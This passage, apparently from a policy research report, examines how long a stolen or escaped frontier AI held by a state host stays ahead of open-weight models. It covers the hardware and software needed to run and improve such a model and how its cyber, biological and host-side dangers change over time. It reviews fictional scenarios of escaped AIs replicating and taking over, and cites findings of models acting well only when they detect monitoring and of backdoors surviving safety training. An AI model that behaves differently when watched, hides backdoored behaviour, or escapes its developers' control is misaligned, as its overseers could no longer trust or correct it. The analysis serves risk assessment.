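and the next-best system catches up after L0/r years. With a lead of 8 points and an improvement of 14 points a year, this takes 8/14 of a year, or about 7 months.

The assumption that open-weight models improve at the same rate as the frontier is rough. On Epoch AI's scale, DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025 and GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, scored 152.0 in June 2026, a gain of just under 9 points a year. The gain is about 12 points a year if measured to Kimi K3, another open-weight model, released a month later. At 9 points a year, the 8-point lead would last almost 11 months.

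A host will keep using a harbored AI for longer if switching to another model takes effort. If the harbored AI starts 8 points ahead of the next-best system, and switching is worth the effort only for a model that is 4 points better, the host will wait until the next-best system has gained 12 points. That takes about 10 months at 14 points a year.

### Four months or seven?

Edwards and Emberson estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months. But they also report an 8-point gap, which equals nearly seven months of progress when the frontier moves by 14 points a year. Most of the difference comes from how they define catching up.

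For each day in the period they studied, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they estimated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these estimates, so a model could pass while probably still being worse. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months.

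The remaining month is well within the margin of error. The 90 percent range for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9 months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

After about four months, a host can no longer be confident that the harbored AI is better than an open-weight model, and after about seven months, the two are probably equal.

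Scores from 2026 show how unevenly a harbored AI's lead can shrink. Suppose a state had obtained GPT-5.5 Pro when it was released on April 23. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but the model is a good example because it led the index at the time, with 161.7 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had 151.0, so the host's lead would have been almost 11 points. GLM-5.2 would have reduced the lead to just under 10 in mid-June, and Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, would have cut it to about 4 a month later. The straight-line formula gives a lead of 7.5 points at that date.

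By mid-August no open-weight model had reached GPT-5.5 Pro's central score. But the top of Kimi K3's 90 percent range, 159.7, was already slightly above the bottom of GPT-5.5 Pro's, 159.0. Judged by central estimates, the lead was still there after almost four months, though a more lenient test might have counted it as gone within three.

Under the half-life formula, a defector's secrets never quite become worthless, but a harbored AI's lead over the host's alternatives reaches zero on a particular day, often because of one release. After that, the AI can still write the same programs and translate the same documents, but the host no longer needs it for those tasks because a better alternative is available.

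### Hosts with fewer alternatives

The seven-month estimate assumes that the host can download and run each new open-weight model. Anyone with an internet connection can download them, so a complete cutoff is hard to imagine. A partial cutoff is more plausible, because the newest models may need more chips than the host has, or its security service may forbid foreign models on secret networks. The companies that publish the best open-weight models might also stop releasing them.

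Any of these would lower r, the yearly improvement of the next-best system, and the lead would last longer:

| Initial lead | 14 points a year | 6 points a year | 3 points a year | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 months | 8 months | 16 months | never closes |
| 8 points | 7 months | 16 months | 32 months | never closes |
| 16 points | 14 months | 32 months | 64 months | never closes |

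The frontier advanced six points a year before reasoning models, and the lower rates are illustrative assumptions. A host whose alternatives never improve could keep using the same harbored AI for as long as it had work for it. The host would still fall behind other states, and the AI would achieve less each year in competitive work, but giving it up would leave the host worse off.

A host may also be limited to one country's suppliers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a host that could use only Chinese models would be in much the same position as one relying on open-weight models. The range matters more than the average, because a state that acquired an American model when the gap was 14 months would have had more than three times as long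 before a Chinese model caught up as one that acquired it when the gap was four months.

A host might also start with a larger lead because developers don't always release their most capable models, and the index covers only models with enough public test results. A thief who reached an internal model could get one more capable than any in the index.

### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

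All these estimates depend on test scores, which may make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, whose questions are not published, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. If so, the real gap is larger than 8 points, and a stolen frontier model would keep its lead for more than seven months. If the gap were 12 points, the lead would last about ten months.

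Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer. It also requires at least four test results before it rates a model. According to Epoch, these precautions reduce the effect of developers picking their best scores, but they can't prevent developers from training a model with particular tests in mind.

How far a model lags behind newer ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, however, GLM-5.2 scores more than 4 points below GPT-5.4, and the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2.

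Tests of particular skills published in the autumn of 2026 point to the longer lag. Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks and about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. Scores on the furniture test had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

The lead could also be smaller than it looks from the outside. A closed model's published scores usually come from tests run on its developer's own service. A thief has to build a substitute for that service, and if the substitute is worse, the stolen copy may fall short of those scores.

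A host can give the harbored AI and the best open-weight model the same sample of the host's own unpublished work and compare the results, rather than rely on published scores. If it repeats the comparison whenever a major open-weight model comes out, it can judge how long the harbored AI stays ahead much better than it could from any general index.

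## What a harbored AI can still produce, and whether it can grow

The seven-month estimate assumes that the host leaves the harbored AI as it was when it arrived, which few hosts would do. A host can get more out of the system in five ways. People often call all five self-improvement, but only further training changes the system's weights.

| Route | What the host must supply | What grows |
|---|---|---|
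| More copies at once | Chips, power, people to check the work | The amount of output |
| More computation per task | Chips and time | The quality of output on hard tasks |
| Better tools and software around the model | Engineers who learn how the model works best | What the model achieves with its software |
| Further training of the same weights | Many more chips per copy, suitable data, specialists | The system itself |
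| Help in building a successor | A whole development program | The host's own program |

### How many copies a host could run

A "copy" can mean either a set of weights loaded onto chips or a single agent working on a task. One loaded set can serve many agents, because the chips process their requests in batches.

Kimi K3, the open-weight model from July 2026, gives a good idea of the hardware a stolen frontier model would need. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range, though that is an outsider's estimate.

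The cloud company Hyperstack found that K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes, enough to fill 20 H100s, older NVIDIA AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of them, at $64 an hour, which left room for the text the model was working on. Newer chips have more memory. K3 barely fits on eight B300s and needs at least 16 B200s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models. Northflank, another cloud company, reports that K3's developer, Moonshot AI, recommends 64 or more AI chips for production use.

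Dividing a host's accelerators by these numbers gives the number of copies it could load at once:

| Accelerators per loaded copy | Host with 1,000 | Host with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (B300) | 125 | 12,500 |
| 16 (B200) | 62 | 6,250 |
| 32 (H100) | 31 | 3,125 |
| 64 (recommended for production) | 15 | 1,562 |

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many AI agents hardware can run at once. It replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the responses become too slow. The test uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. NVIDIA reports that one of its GB300 chips supported 57.5 agents at once, while an H200, from the previous generation, supported only 1.4. At those rates, 1,000 GB300s could run 57,500 agents and 100,000 could run 5.75 million. The same numbers of H200s could run 1,400 and 140,000.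 Even the smallest of these totals exceeds the roughly 1,200 agents that METR counted in the Hugging Face incident.

These are rough figures. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and thinks it may have more room for improvement. K3 is also larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a host could probably run fewer agents on it. Still, Quilici and colleagues got a result of the same order of magnitude, running 384 coding sessions at once on eight B300s, or 48 per chip. They used a newer version of the DeepSeek model and much longer texts, and did not hold the system to the same speed targets.

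Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. At the same ratios, an installation equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need about 210 megawatts and cost $7.9 billion, while one equivalent to 1,000 would need 2.1 megawatts and cost $79 million. Many governments could afford the smaller installation, but the larger one would be a national project.

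Obtaining the chips may be harder than affording them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China can also make its own chips, but Epoch AI estimates that a shortage of fast memory will hold Huawei back for years. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would be about 11 percent of NVIDIA's.

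A host also needs engineers who can make the model run well. This was difficult even for K3, whose weights are public and whose launch had the support of chip makers. Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's chips handled short requests on the first day, but the standard software was unusable on them for long agent sessions during the first week. NVIDIA's B200 also performed badly at first, because two techniques the model needed for speed would not work together. vLLM's developers had to redesign part of its memory management for K3. Thieves who took only the weights of a closed model would have to work out the model's design and then write such software themselves.

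Good software can multiply the output of the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. On 16 GB300s, this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second without making its answers worse. But the small model has to suit the large one, so a host would need to train one for its stolen system.

Running more copies of the AI gets more work done, but it doesn't make each copy more capable. It helps most with work that divides easily, such as translating intercepted documents or searching many programs for flaws. If the model misreads a certain kind of document, all the copies will tend to misread it, and somebody still has to check the results.

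### More computation per task

A host can use its chips to take on harder tasks by letting the model reason for longer before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six reasoning-effort settings on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With the standard *harness*, the software that passes the games to the model and returns its moves, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort, 38.6 percent at medium and 62.7 percent at maximum.

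Astra's score didn't rise steadily with more reasoning. It scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort. The full test also cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than without reasoning ($49,791), presumably because a model that reasons before each move wastes fewer moves.

The host can also let the model try a task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

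1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds one time in ten would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88 percent of the time. In practice the chance is lower, because copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons. More attempts also don't help the host with a task that the model can never do.

Repeated attempts help only if the host can recognize a success. In hacking this is often easy, because an agent either gets into the system or doesn't. But if 20 copies write 20 different forecasts of a rival's foreign policy, the host can't quickly tell which one is right.

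### Better software around the same weights

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 changed even more when ARC Prize replaced the harness. At maximum effort, the same model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. Its best score with the adapter was 99.9 percent, at high effort. ARC Prize published these results together.

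The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter cut total tokens by 49 percent. It also made the reasoning setting almost irrelevant, since the lowest score at any setting was 96.7 percent. The benefit of more computation per task can therefore depend heavily on the harness, and a host that uses scarce chips for longer reasoning may be compensating for poor software.

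OpenAI had already found a similar effect in a weaker model. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent once the company kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long.

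OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than a low score suggests, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that the harness matters a great deal. Its effect on a host's everyday work is less certain, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and remembering earlier events is unusually important in them.

Neither result involved changing the weights. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them the same way in its products. If a host stole the weights and wrote a crude harness, improving that harness might double or triple the model's scores, but much of the gain would only recover ability the model already had. Such gains run out once the host's harness is as good as the developer's.

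The system can also help write the software around it. In another ARC Prize test, Astra could run its own code and wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. A harbored AI could build up similar tools for the host's tasks, and later sessions could use them even though the weights stayed the same.

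*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains on a common scale. It reviewed published results for better prompts, tools, surrounding software, ways of choosing among answers, and training data. For each technique, it estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase on the relevant benchmark, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

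Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Current models often come with training in tool use and long reasoning that 2023 models lacked, so a host cannot count on gaining as much again. The ARC-AGI-3 results are newer evidence that large gains remain possible on some tasks, but they don't translate into a gain in training compute or ECI points.

### Further training of the same weights

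A host can make the system itself more capable by continuing its training. The host might show the model examples of good work, or let it attempt tasks and adjust its weights to make successful behavior more likely. The second method, reinforcement learning, doesn't require examples from a more capable teacher, but the host must be able to grade the results reliably.

A developer can improve a large model this way within months, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. That model came out in June 2026, and by October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, which Quilici and colleagues describe as GLM-5.2 with additional training. But Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 itself and presumably still had the data, code and staff that had produced it.

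Davidson and colleagues found that this kind of additional training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Large-scale reinforcement learning can cost far more, because the model must make many attempts at each kind of task. Even a short training run needs much more memory than using the model. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and the values used to adjust them. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 44,800 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 560 H100s before any training data is loaded.

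A host with 1,000 H100s could therefore retrain one copy of such a model, but it would have to give up more than half of its other work meanwhile. A host with 100,000 could try many versions at once. Methods that leave the main weights alone and train a small addition to them need less hardware, and may be enough to teach the system a particular task or file format. They are less promising for keeping up with the frontier.

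Data may limit the host more than chips do. A security service has plenty of secret documents, but they may not make good training material. The host would need thousands of tasks with reliable ways to score the answers, because a model will learn to exploit a bad scorer. It could use the harbored AI to generate tasks and answers, but then it would have to catch the system's mistakes before training on them.

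A model that has written reports for a ministry for a year is no better at it than on the first day, unless the host keeps useful notes for it to read or trains it on the results. By contrast, an engineer like von Braun learned from each rocket without anyone having to arrange it.

### Help in building a successor

The host might instead use the harbored AI to help build a new model. The AI could write code, plan experiments and produce training data. This could make the host's development program faster or better even if the AI's own abilities stayed the same.

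The leading developers report rapid growth in this use of AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

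Neither measure shows how much faster the research went. If the AI-led work had previously taken 26 percent of the time and the AI then did it instantly, the research would have gone at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, provided everything else took as long as before. Spending figures don't show the speedup either, because they measure what goes into the research rather than what comes out. For example, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI.

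Outside tests are less encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished papers by people who had written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Two studies are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

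These results suggest that a harbored AI would be most useful to a host that already has good researchers. It could do much of their engineering while they decided which questions were worth asking and whether the answers made sense. A host without such researchers would have trouble recognizing when a result that looked like an advance was actually a failure.

The host would also need enough computing power to train the successor. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the chips at Horinger can do 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second at 8-bit precision. Training usually needs higher precision, which roughly halves the speed, and might run at 40 percent of that reduced speed. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months at Horinger and about 40 years for a host with the equivalent of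 1,000 H100s. Frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and a run five times the size of Grok 4's would take two and a half years at Horinger.

A final training run also depends on earlier experiments. The origin side has records of what failed, collections of filtered data, private tests and people who know why they chose one method over another. The weights contain little of this. Chinese developers face an additional difficulty if they rely on domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented. A strong harbored AI might help to fix that software, but doing so would take time away from other work.

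If the host succeeds, the new model may be better than the harbored AI and replace it. A defector who trains younger officers can also make himself unnecessary, but he may be able to hold back what he knows.

### What growth does to the lead

The formula for the lead can include the host's improvements to the harbored AI. Let g be the number of ECI points by which the host improves it each year, beyond whatever it could do for the next-best system. The lead after t years is then

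L(t) = L0 − (r − g) × t

If g is smaller than r, the next-best system catches up after L0/(r − g) years. In the earlier example, the harbored AI starts 8 points ahead (L0) and the next-best system improves by 14 points a year (r). If the host improves the harbored AI by 7 points a year (g), the lead lasts 8/7 of a year, or about 14 months instead of seven. If the host improves it by 14 points a year, the lead stays at 8 points, and above that rate it grows.

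Small differences in g matter most when g is close to r. An improvement of 3.5 points a year extends the lead to only about nine months, but 10.5 points a year extends it to 27 months. The frontier itself improves by 14 points a year, a pace the leading developers sustain with their own data, staff and enormous numbers of chips. A host that could match that pace with somebody else's model would nearly be a leading developer itself, and would have less need of a stolen system.

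g excludes any improvement the host could also make to the next-best system, which removes much of the apparent advantage. A host that builds a better harness for the harbored AI can probably adapt that harness to the open-weight Kimi K3. The same training tasks may improve both models, and the same chips can run either. Suppose the host's work adds 7 points a year to the harbored AI, but half of that gain would also have been available for Kimi K3. Then g is only 3.5, and the lead lasts nine months. If the whole gain carries over, g is zero and the host has two better models, but the lead still lasts seven months.

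Many gains also come only once. If better software gave the harbored AI a one-time advantage of 4 points over the open-weight model, its lead would start at 12 points and last about ten months. A host that saw this improvement in the first month and expected another like it every month would badly overestimate the system's future lead.

Work on a successor can even shorten the harbored AI's lead. If the host's own model becomes the next-best system and, with the harbored AI's help, improves by 17 points a year instead of 14, it closes an 8-point gap in less than six months. The host is then better off, but it can also give up the harbored AI more easily.

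There are no public data on what g would be for a real host. The examples from OpenAI, ARC Prize and Z.ai show that a system can improve after initial training, but the developers or testers who improved these systems had access to the origin side's own tools. A host with only the weights would probably do worse at first.

### What published scenarios assume

Several writers have imagined what escaped AI systems would do, and they disagree about how the systems would grow. Anestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress. In its scenario, escaped AIs begin to copy themselves across rented computers in mid-2026, and about 100,000 are running by November. They can improve only by retraining their existing weights and building better software around them. They remain well behind the leading laboratories' systems,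 partly because they lack the computing power for more ambitious improvements.

In early 2027 the escaped AIs gain access to a better model. China steals Agent-2, the fictional leading system, and the United States deploys its own copies for cyberattacks. Some of those copies rent computers from a cloud provider, where someone extracts the weights and sells access. Agent-2 soon replaces most of the older escaped AIs, and by April there are about a million escaped AIs in all. The older systems' own improvements matter much less than the arrival of a newer model.

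Other scenarios assume much faster growth. In Gwern Branwen's story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an escaped AI takes over a billion devices and uses them to train a far more powerful successor. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, escaped copies cooperate with a copy still inside the developer, where most of the improvement continues to happen. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* instead assumes that shortages of data and computing power slow everyone down, and its escaped AIs play a smaller part.

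These stories are not evidence of how quickly a harbored AI would improve, because each writer chose the rate, but they help show what the rate depends on. In the stories where the AI improves quickly, it has either a huge supply of computers or continued access to its developer's training program, while Anestrand's escaped AIs have neither.

A state host would fall somewhere in between. It could offer far more computing power than an AI could rent in secret. At NVIDIA's rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, fewer than 2,000 GB300s could run 100,000 agents. But unless the host was already a strong AI developer, it couldn't offer anything like the origin side's training program.

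## Whether a harbored AI becomes less dangerous as it ages

A stolen model that newer ones have overtaken is, like an old fighter plane, less of a threat to the countries its host might attack with it. But the host itself may be in more danger the longer it keeps the system, because it will probably rely on the system more and more.

### Dangerous to whom, and compared with what

The system endangers the host if it damages the host's networks or misleads its officials, and it endangers the host's rivals if the host uses it to break into their computers or design weapons. Some harm could reach everyone, such as an epidemic or an attack by a system that nobody controls any longer. Everyone would also be worse off if a second thief stole the weights from the host and sold them.

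*Absolute danger* is the harm a system could do, given its access and the defenses it faces. *Marginal danger* is the harm it adds beyond what other available systems make possible. A frozen copy's underlying ability stays the same, so its absolute danger changes mainly when its access, its tools or the defenses against it change. Its marginal danger can fall even if all of these stay the same, because other people now have equally capable systems.

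Suppose that each holder of a certain kind of system has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a particular disaster, independently of the others. If n others already hold one, the harbored AI raises the chance of at least one disaster by 0.01 × 0.99^n:

| Other holders | Chance of disaster without the harbored AI | Chance with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 0.9 points |
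| 100 | 63.4% | 63.8% | 0.4 points |

With a hundred other holders, the harbored AI adds less than half as much risk as it would alone, but the disaster has become more likely than not. Its low marginal danger is a reason to worry less about this particular system, though the world may be far less safe. The figures in the last column also fall only because they measure the chance that any disaster happens at all. If each disaster did separate damage, one more holder would add the same expected harm however many there already were.

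Marginal danger is easiest to apply when the host intends the harm. A host that wants to attack a rival would presumably use its next-best system if it lacked the harbored one, so only the difference between the two matters. The concept is harder to apply when the system does something its host never asked for, because equally capable systems elsewhere don't protect the host from the one inside its own ministries.

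### The argument that danger falls with age

A harbored AI may become less dangerous to others as it ages, for two reasons, if its host leaves it unchanged. Other people soon obtain systems that are just as capable, so the harbored AI adds little to what they could already do. Defenders also obtain better systems and use them to remove the weaknesses it could have attacked.

The first two steps resemble a model of how AI capabilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a system's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

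p = f(i)

As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same money buys more performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Together, the two effects mean that a company that spends heavily on compute reaches a dangerous capability first. A firm with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the big spender has moved well beyond it. Companies in the lead could use this advantage to find and fix weaknesses before less capable models can exploit them.

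The curves in the model are schematic, so they don't show how long any of this takes. Pilz and colleagues also point out that leaders can widen their advantage by spending more each year and keeping their methods secret, while others can catch up at once if a leader publishes its weights or a thief takes them. Governments normally have some time to prepare after a leader discovers a dangerous capability and before it spreads to others. If a host gets its harbored AI by stealing a new model, its rivals lose that time, because the AI it can attack with is immediately as capable as the best AI they have for defense.

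The defenders' advantage can also disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. If some kind of attack had a similar ceiling, a newer model would be no better at stopping it than the old one was at carrying it out. The leaders could still run more copies, but otherwise the result would depend on whether attack or defense was inherently easier.

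The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly others catch up in hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares the release dates of open and closed models with similar results. On 70 short tasks, ranging from work for technically minded beginners to expert work, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

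The gap may have stopped narrowing. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, which had come within about 4 points of GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, and found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models on preliminary cyber tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber skills and found a lag at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so we can't tell from their figures whether the gap has changed since July.

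On any of these estimates, freely available models would match a stolen frontier model at hacking within about seven months, unless its developer had just made another jump like the ones in April. AISI also stresses that nobody can recall published weights or reliably enforce safeguards on them. After that, persuading the host to delete its stolen copy would give a rival little protection from hacking, since the host could download a model that hacks about as well the same day.

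### Software flaws and patches

The part of the argument about defenders is strongest for software. Once a programmer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an old model that relied on the flaw must find another, and a newer model may have found the others first.

An AISI test from December 2026 shows how much a few months can matter. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security than the earlier network and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

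Good security can thus keep out an older model even when a slightly newer one gets in. But the same GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. An old model that fails against a hardened network may still succeed against the ordinary networks most organizations have.

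Zero Energy also doesn't directly test the claim about patching, because the network stayed the same while the attackers changed. A direct test would keep the same attacker and have newer models repair the network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and the network lacked software updates from September onward. Help Net Security adds that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions probably made the newer models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-staffed company. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same help, its failure is more informative.

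Patching protects only the systems that get patched. Suppose an old model could exploit 100 flaws, 90 in systems that somebody maintains and 10 in systems that nobody can update. If defenders fix half of the remaining maintainable flaws every month, only one or two of the 90 are left after six months, but all 10 of the others remain, and an attacker may need just one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre evidently has such systems in mind. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports its advice to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively.

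Many organizations would struggle to work that fast. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical flaws that researchers disclosed in October, which people in the field called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet's software. That is plausible in the long run, but announcing a flaw also informs attackers, so an old model can become more dangerous for a while to anyone who is slow to install the fix.

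Some defenders also can't use the better systems that are supposed to protect them. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models, because both companies restrict what those models will do in cybersecurity. It used GLM-5.2 instead. If a host attacked a small country or an ordinary hospital, the host's old stolen model might well be more capable than anything the defenders could use.

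### Biological knowledge

Biology has no equivalent of a software update that a company can send to millions of machines overnight. If a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, its help would be just as useful years later unless a vaccine, treatment or other obstacle had emerged. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker one. They also note that some specialized biological models need comparatively little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much training compute as the language model GPT-3. An old system can therefore still pose a biological risk after it has fallen far behind on general benchmarks.

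Defenses exist, but they are slow and expensive. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose a distributed system, modeled on civil defense, for producing countermeasures rapidly. They admit they have not found a satisfactory answer to the spread of such abilities to small groups, partly because governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. Physical obstacles also help, since an attacker still has to obtain materials, make the agent and release it without getting caught.

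How much AI models add to this danger is uncertain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) contrasts two RAND studies. One, from January 2024, found no statistically significant improvement in plans for biological attacks when people had help from a language model. The other, from December 2025, found that then-current models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. The studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the later one doesn't simply overturn the earlier one. But a model stolen in 2026 would be newer than those in either study, so the earlier, more reassuring result is less relevant to it.

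If a harbored AI does give serious help in biology, the danger it adds will still decline as open-weight models reach the same level. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber skills, so it can't be used to date that decline. The decline wouldn't be good news, because it would happen mostly through more people having something just as dangerous. In software, by contrast, an old model matters less partly because newer ones have helped to repair what it could attack.

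### Danger to the host

The danger to the host depends on how likely the system is to work against it and how much damage the system could do with its access. Both can increase over time.

Access is the more predictable of the two. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes that organizations usually restrict what an AI system can read and do, but face more pressure to relax these restrictions as the system becomes more capable. An analyst's assistant is more useful if it can read more files, and a planning tool is more useful if it can reach the command systems. A harbored AI that performed well for a year would create the same pressure even if its ability hadn't changed, because its operators would come to trust it.

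Even if that trust is reasonable, it can leave the host worse off. Suppose the host initially sees a 10 percent chance that the system is misaligned, and a 50 percent chance that a misaligned system would reveal itself within a year. After a year without trouble, the chance of misalignment is about 5 percent, since 0.05/0.95 is roughly 0.053. If the host then gives the system enough access to do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is about five times what it was at the start.

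This calculation may understate the expected harm, because a model can behave differently when it appears to be under observation. CNAS reports that on some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. If the harbored AI behaved well only when it detected monitoring, the quiet year would not be evidence of safety, and the expected harm would be ten times higher.

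A harbored system becomes more dangerous as it grows more capable if it has learned the wrong objective. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets. Greater capability might only make it better at finding them. A host that retrains a misaligned system for better results could end up with a more effective opponent. Training the system to behave better may not work either. CNAS cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to behave harmfully when they saw a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training.

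The host also comes to depend on the system's work. If the system replaces a department's analysts, the people who could have spotted a subtle error find other jobs. After a few years, the host may be unable to judge the system's work, or to switch the system off without losing the service.

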